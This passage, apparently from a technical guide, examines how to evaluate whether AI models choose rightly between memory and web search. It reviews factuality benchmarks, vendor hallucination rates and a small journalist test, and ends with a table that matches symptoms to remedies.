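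With the earlier illustrative penalties of 10 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a search, A's average penalty is about 1.4 per question and B's is about 1.2. B also scores higher on AdaSearch's search-decision F1, at 0.93 to A's 0.33. But B may still be the worse choice for a news service. If 45 of its 60 skipped searches were on changed facts, it gave outdated answers to 30% of the questions about changed facts, which can't be seen from the overall rate of 15%.

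These rates are uncertain because the groups are small. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for B's 15% and 7 points for the 30%. The developer should score unanswerable questions separately, by counting correct abstentions, and can use tokens per correctness to compare efficiency.

### Public tests of memory

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. Models answer them without tools. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and corrected or dropped questions with conflicting sources. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the selection favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and, in part, for three later models. This keeps the test hard but makes it a little unfair to those models.

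The main score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the share answered correctly and a is the share attempted, the F1 is 2c/(1 + a). Another guess raises the score on average if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. When the test came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. The score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards some answers that are probably wrong.

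Google DeepMind (December 2025) tested its own models on its own benchmark and reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leaves open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises wrong answers more heavily. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models had no tools and were told to answer only if confident. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Partly right answers and abstentions count as zero, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

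Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, not among the answers it gave. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%, but an answer from either model was more likely to be wrong than right, leaving aside partly right answers. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Haiku's rate was lower because it abstained much more often, which is valuable if the assistant can then search.

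Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for a new version of the benchmark, which the company launched in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is therefore a better choice than Fable 5.1 if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

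The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with older ones. On the old version, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Fable 5.1 with 43. New models can also change the ranking quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and several others among that month's releases.

The test measures how much a model knows and how readily it abstains well, but it is poor at detecting outdated answers. In the original version, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned information first published in 2025.

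### Public tests of search

The FACTS suite covers memory, search, answers based on a supplied document, and descriptions of images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average in December 2025, at 68.8%, according to Google DeepMind. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, gives the scores for each part.

| Model | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
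| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The models differ much less with search than without it, so a model with a low memory score may still suit an assistant that searches well. But the two parts use different questions, so the 43-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't measure how much search would add on any one set. Measuring that requires running the same questions with and without tools. We also can't learn much about the choice of source from an average that includes image descriptions.

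FreshQA, from 2023, comes closer to testing for stale answers. It includes questions whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast, as well as questions with a false premise. The answer key has been reissued as facts change, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same edition. An assistant that searches every time can do well, because FreshQA scores the answer and not the decision to search.

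SealQA, from 2025, resembles the run with misleading results. Web searches for its questions tend to return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. A good score shows that a model can find the correct answer among bad pages, but not that it can identify when not to search.

### Testing the decision itself

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, graded the model's choice of source separately from the result. Of their 1,076 tasks, published in June, 310 require tools, 398 require none, and 368 combine the two, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there. They tested 18 models in two ways. In one, the model only lists the tools it would need. In the other, it does the task as usual, and the researchers record the tools it calls.

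Both scores measure the overlap between the model's set of tools, X, and the required set, T:

J = (number of tools in both X and T) / (number of tools in either)

If a task requires only a weather service and the model calls both that and an encyclopedia, J is 1/2. If a task requires no tools, J is 1 if the model calls none and 0 if it calls any, so the average J on these tasks is the share on which the model called no tools.

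On tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 scored 59% and GPT-5.5 only 33%, so GPT-5.5 called an unnecessary tool about two thirds of the time. In 45% of these tasks, it correctly said that no tool was needed and then called one anyway. More training examples of that judgement are unlikely to help, because the judgement was already right. Training has to base rewards on whether the model actually calls a tool. Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the same tasks correctly but called tools on about four fifths of them, which a test that checked only the answers would miss.

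When Li and colleagues also added irrelevant tools to the list, models judged and acted correctly less often in all three groups of tasks. Developers should therefore test an assistant with all the tools it will have when deployed, not just a search engine.

The test's main weakness for judging factual questions is how the researchers decided which tasks require tools. They used six criteria, such as whether a task involves live data, private data or heavy computation. None covers stable facts too obscure for a model to have learned, and each task's label is the same for every model. The test is therefore better at measuring whether a model avoids unnecessary tool use on tasks such as translation and summarising than whether it can identify the limits of its own memory. GPT-5 helped generate the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that this may affect its score.

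### Developers' own error rates

Developers also publish error rates from their own tests, often in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. In a 2025 test on ChatGPT conversations with browsing turned on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's thinking version were wrong, compared with 12.7% for its older o3 model. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22% of o3's.

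OpenAI later gave very different figures. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's account of the company's documents, gives average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. It also reports that browsing lowered GPT-5.2's rate. The two published rates for GPT-5 Thinking, 4.5% and 16.8%, were measured under different conditions, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other.

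The figures for 2026 are also OpenAI's own, and they make it hard to judge how well the assistant chooses its source. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* describes a test on financial, medical and legal prompts. Responses with a factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna. These are relative reductions, so a 68% fall could be from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%.

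*GPT-6 Astra Review*, a personal blog, puts GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, down from 12.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the model's system card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

An update can also make an assistant less accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI gave users of the free version of ChatGPT a new version of GPT-6 Luna with shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower ones than the August model. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart. Developers building on such a model should rerun their tests after every update,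 even one that is supposed to change only the tone.

A model's error rate with browsing depends on how often it searches, what it finds and how well it reads the results, so even a well-documented rate doesn't show on its own whether the model chose the right source. To judge that, a developer needs error rates for the same questions with and without browsing, along with the number of searches.

### What five questions can show

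Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* reports a September 2026 test in which a journalist asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent events and products. ChatGPT and Gemini named the iPhone 18 Pro models and the folding iPhone Duo as Apple's latest phones. Claude named the iPhone 17 series, even though search was enabled. ChatGPT answered all five questions correctly, Gemini four and Claude two.

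The iPhone answer is enough to prove that an assistant with a search tool can still give outdated information. But without the record of tool calls, a reader can't tell whether Claude skipped the search or found an old page.

Another answer shows that the cause may vary. When asked for Anthropic's newest flagship, Claude 4.6 named Claude Opus 5 but also mentioned Claude Fable 5.1, which it wrongly described as not yet widely available. Both models came out after Claude 4.6, so it must have gotten their names from its context. It had at least some current information but got the details wrong.

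Five questions are too few to establish how often an assistant fails or which one is best. ChatGPT did better than Claude on three questions and the same on the other two. If the two were equally good, the same one would win all three questions on which they differed a quarter of the time. ChatGPT's perfect score is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. To rule out a rate above 5%, a tester would need about 60 questions without a failure. The journalist also chose subjects where products change quickly, so the results are weak evidence of how the assistants handle questions on history or science.

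### From symptom to remedy

The best place to start diagnosing a wrong answer is the record of tool calls and retrieved pages, because the same mistake can have several causes. After any fix, the developer should repeat all four runs, since a change that stops the assistant from searching too little can easily make it search too much.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A stale answer without a search | The model treats a changing fact as stable. | Train on facts of that kind that changed after the cutoff, and don't penalise searches for them. |
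| A stale answer after a search | The search returned an old page, or the model preferred its memory to a current one. | If the page was old, improve the ranking and record how long pages stay valid. If it was current, train on conflicts between memory and newer text. |
| Right without tools, wrong with search | The model searches needlessly or copies poor pages. | Choose better sources, and add false passages about facts the model knows to the training data. |
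| A search for almost every question | Training rewarded only right answers. | Charge a small amount for each search on stable facts, and check that accuracy holds. |
| The model says it needs no tool, then calls one | Its judgement is right, but its actions don't follow it. | Reward the actual calls as well as the stated judgement. |
| An invented answer after a failed search | The training data had few examples of failing tools. | Add errors and empty results, with answers that admit the failure. |
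| "I don't know" to questions the model can answer | The labels came from another model, or training rewarded abstention too much. | Measure the solve rates again and relabel the examples. |
| A plausible but wrong quotation or identifier | The model wrote it from memory. | Require it to copy the text from a source. |
| A sudden fall in accuracy with the same model | The answer key is out of date, or the search results have changed. | Check the key and the stored pages before retraining anything. |
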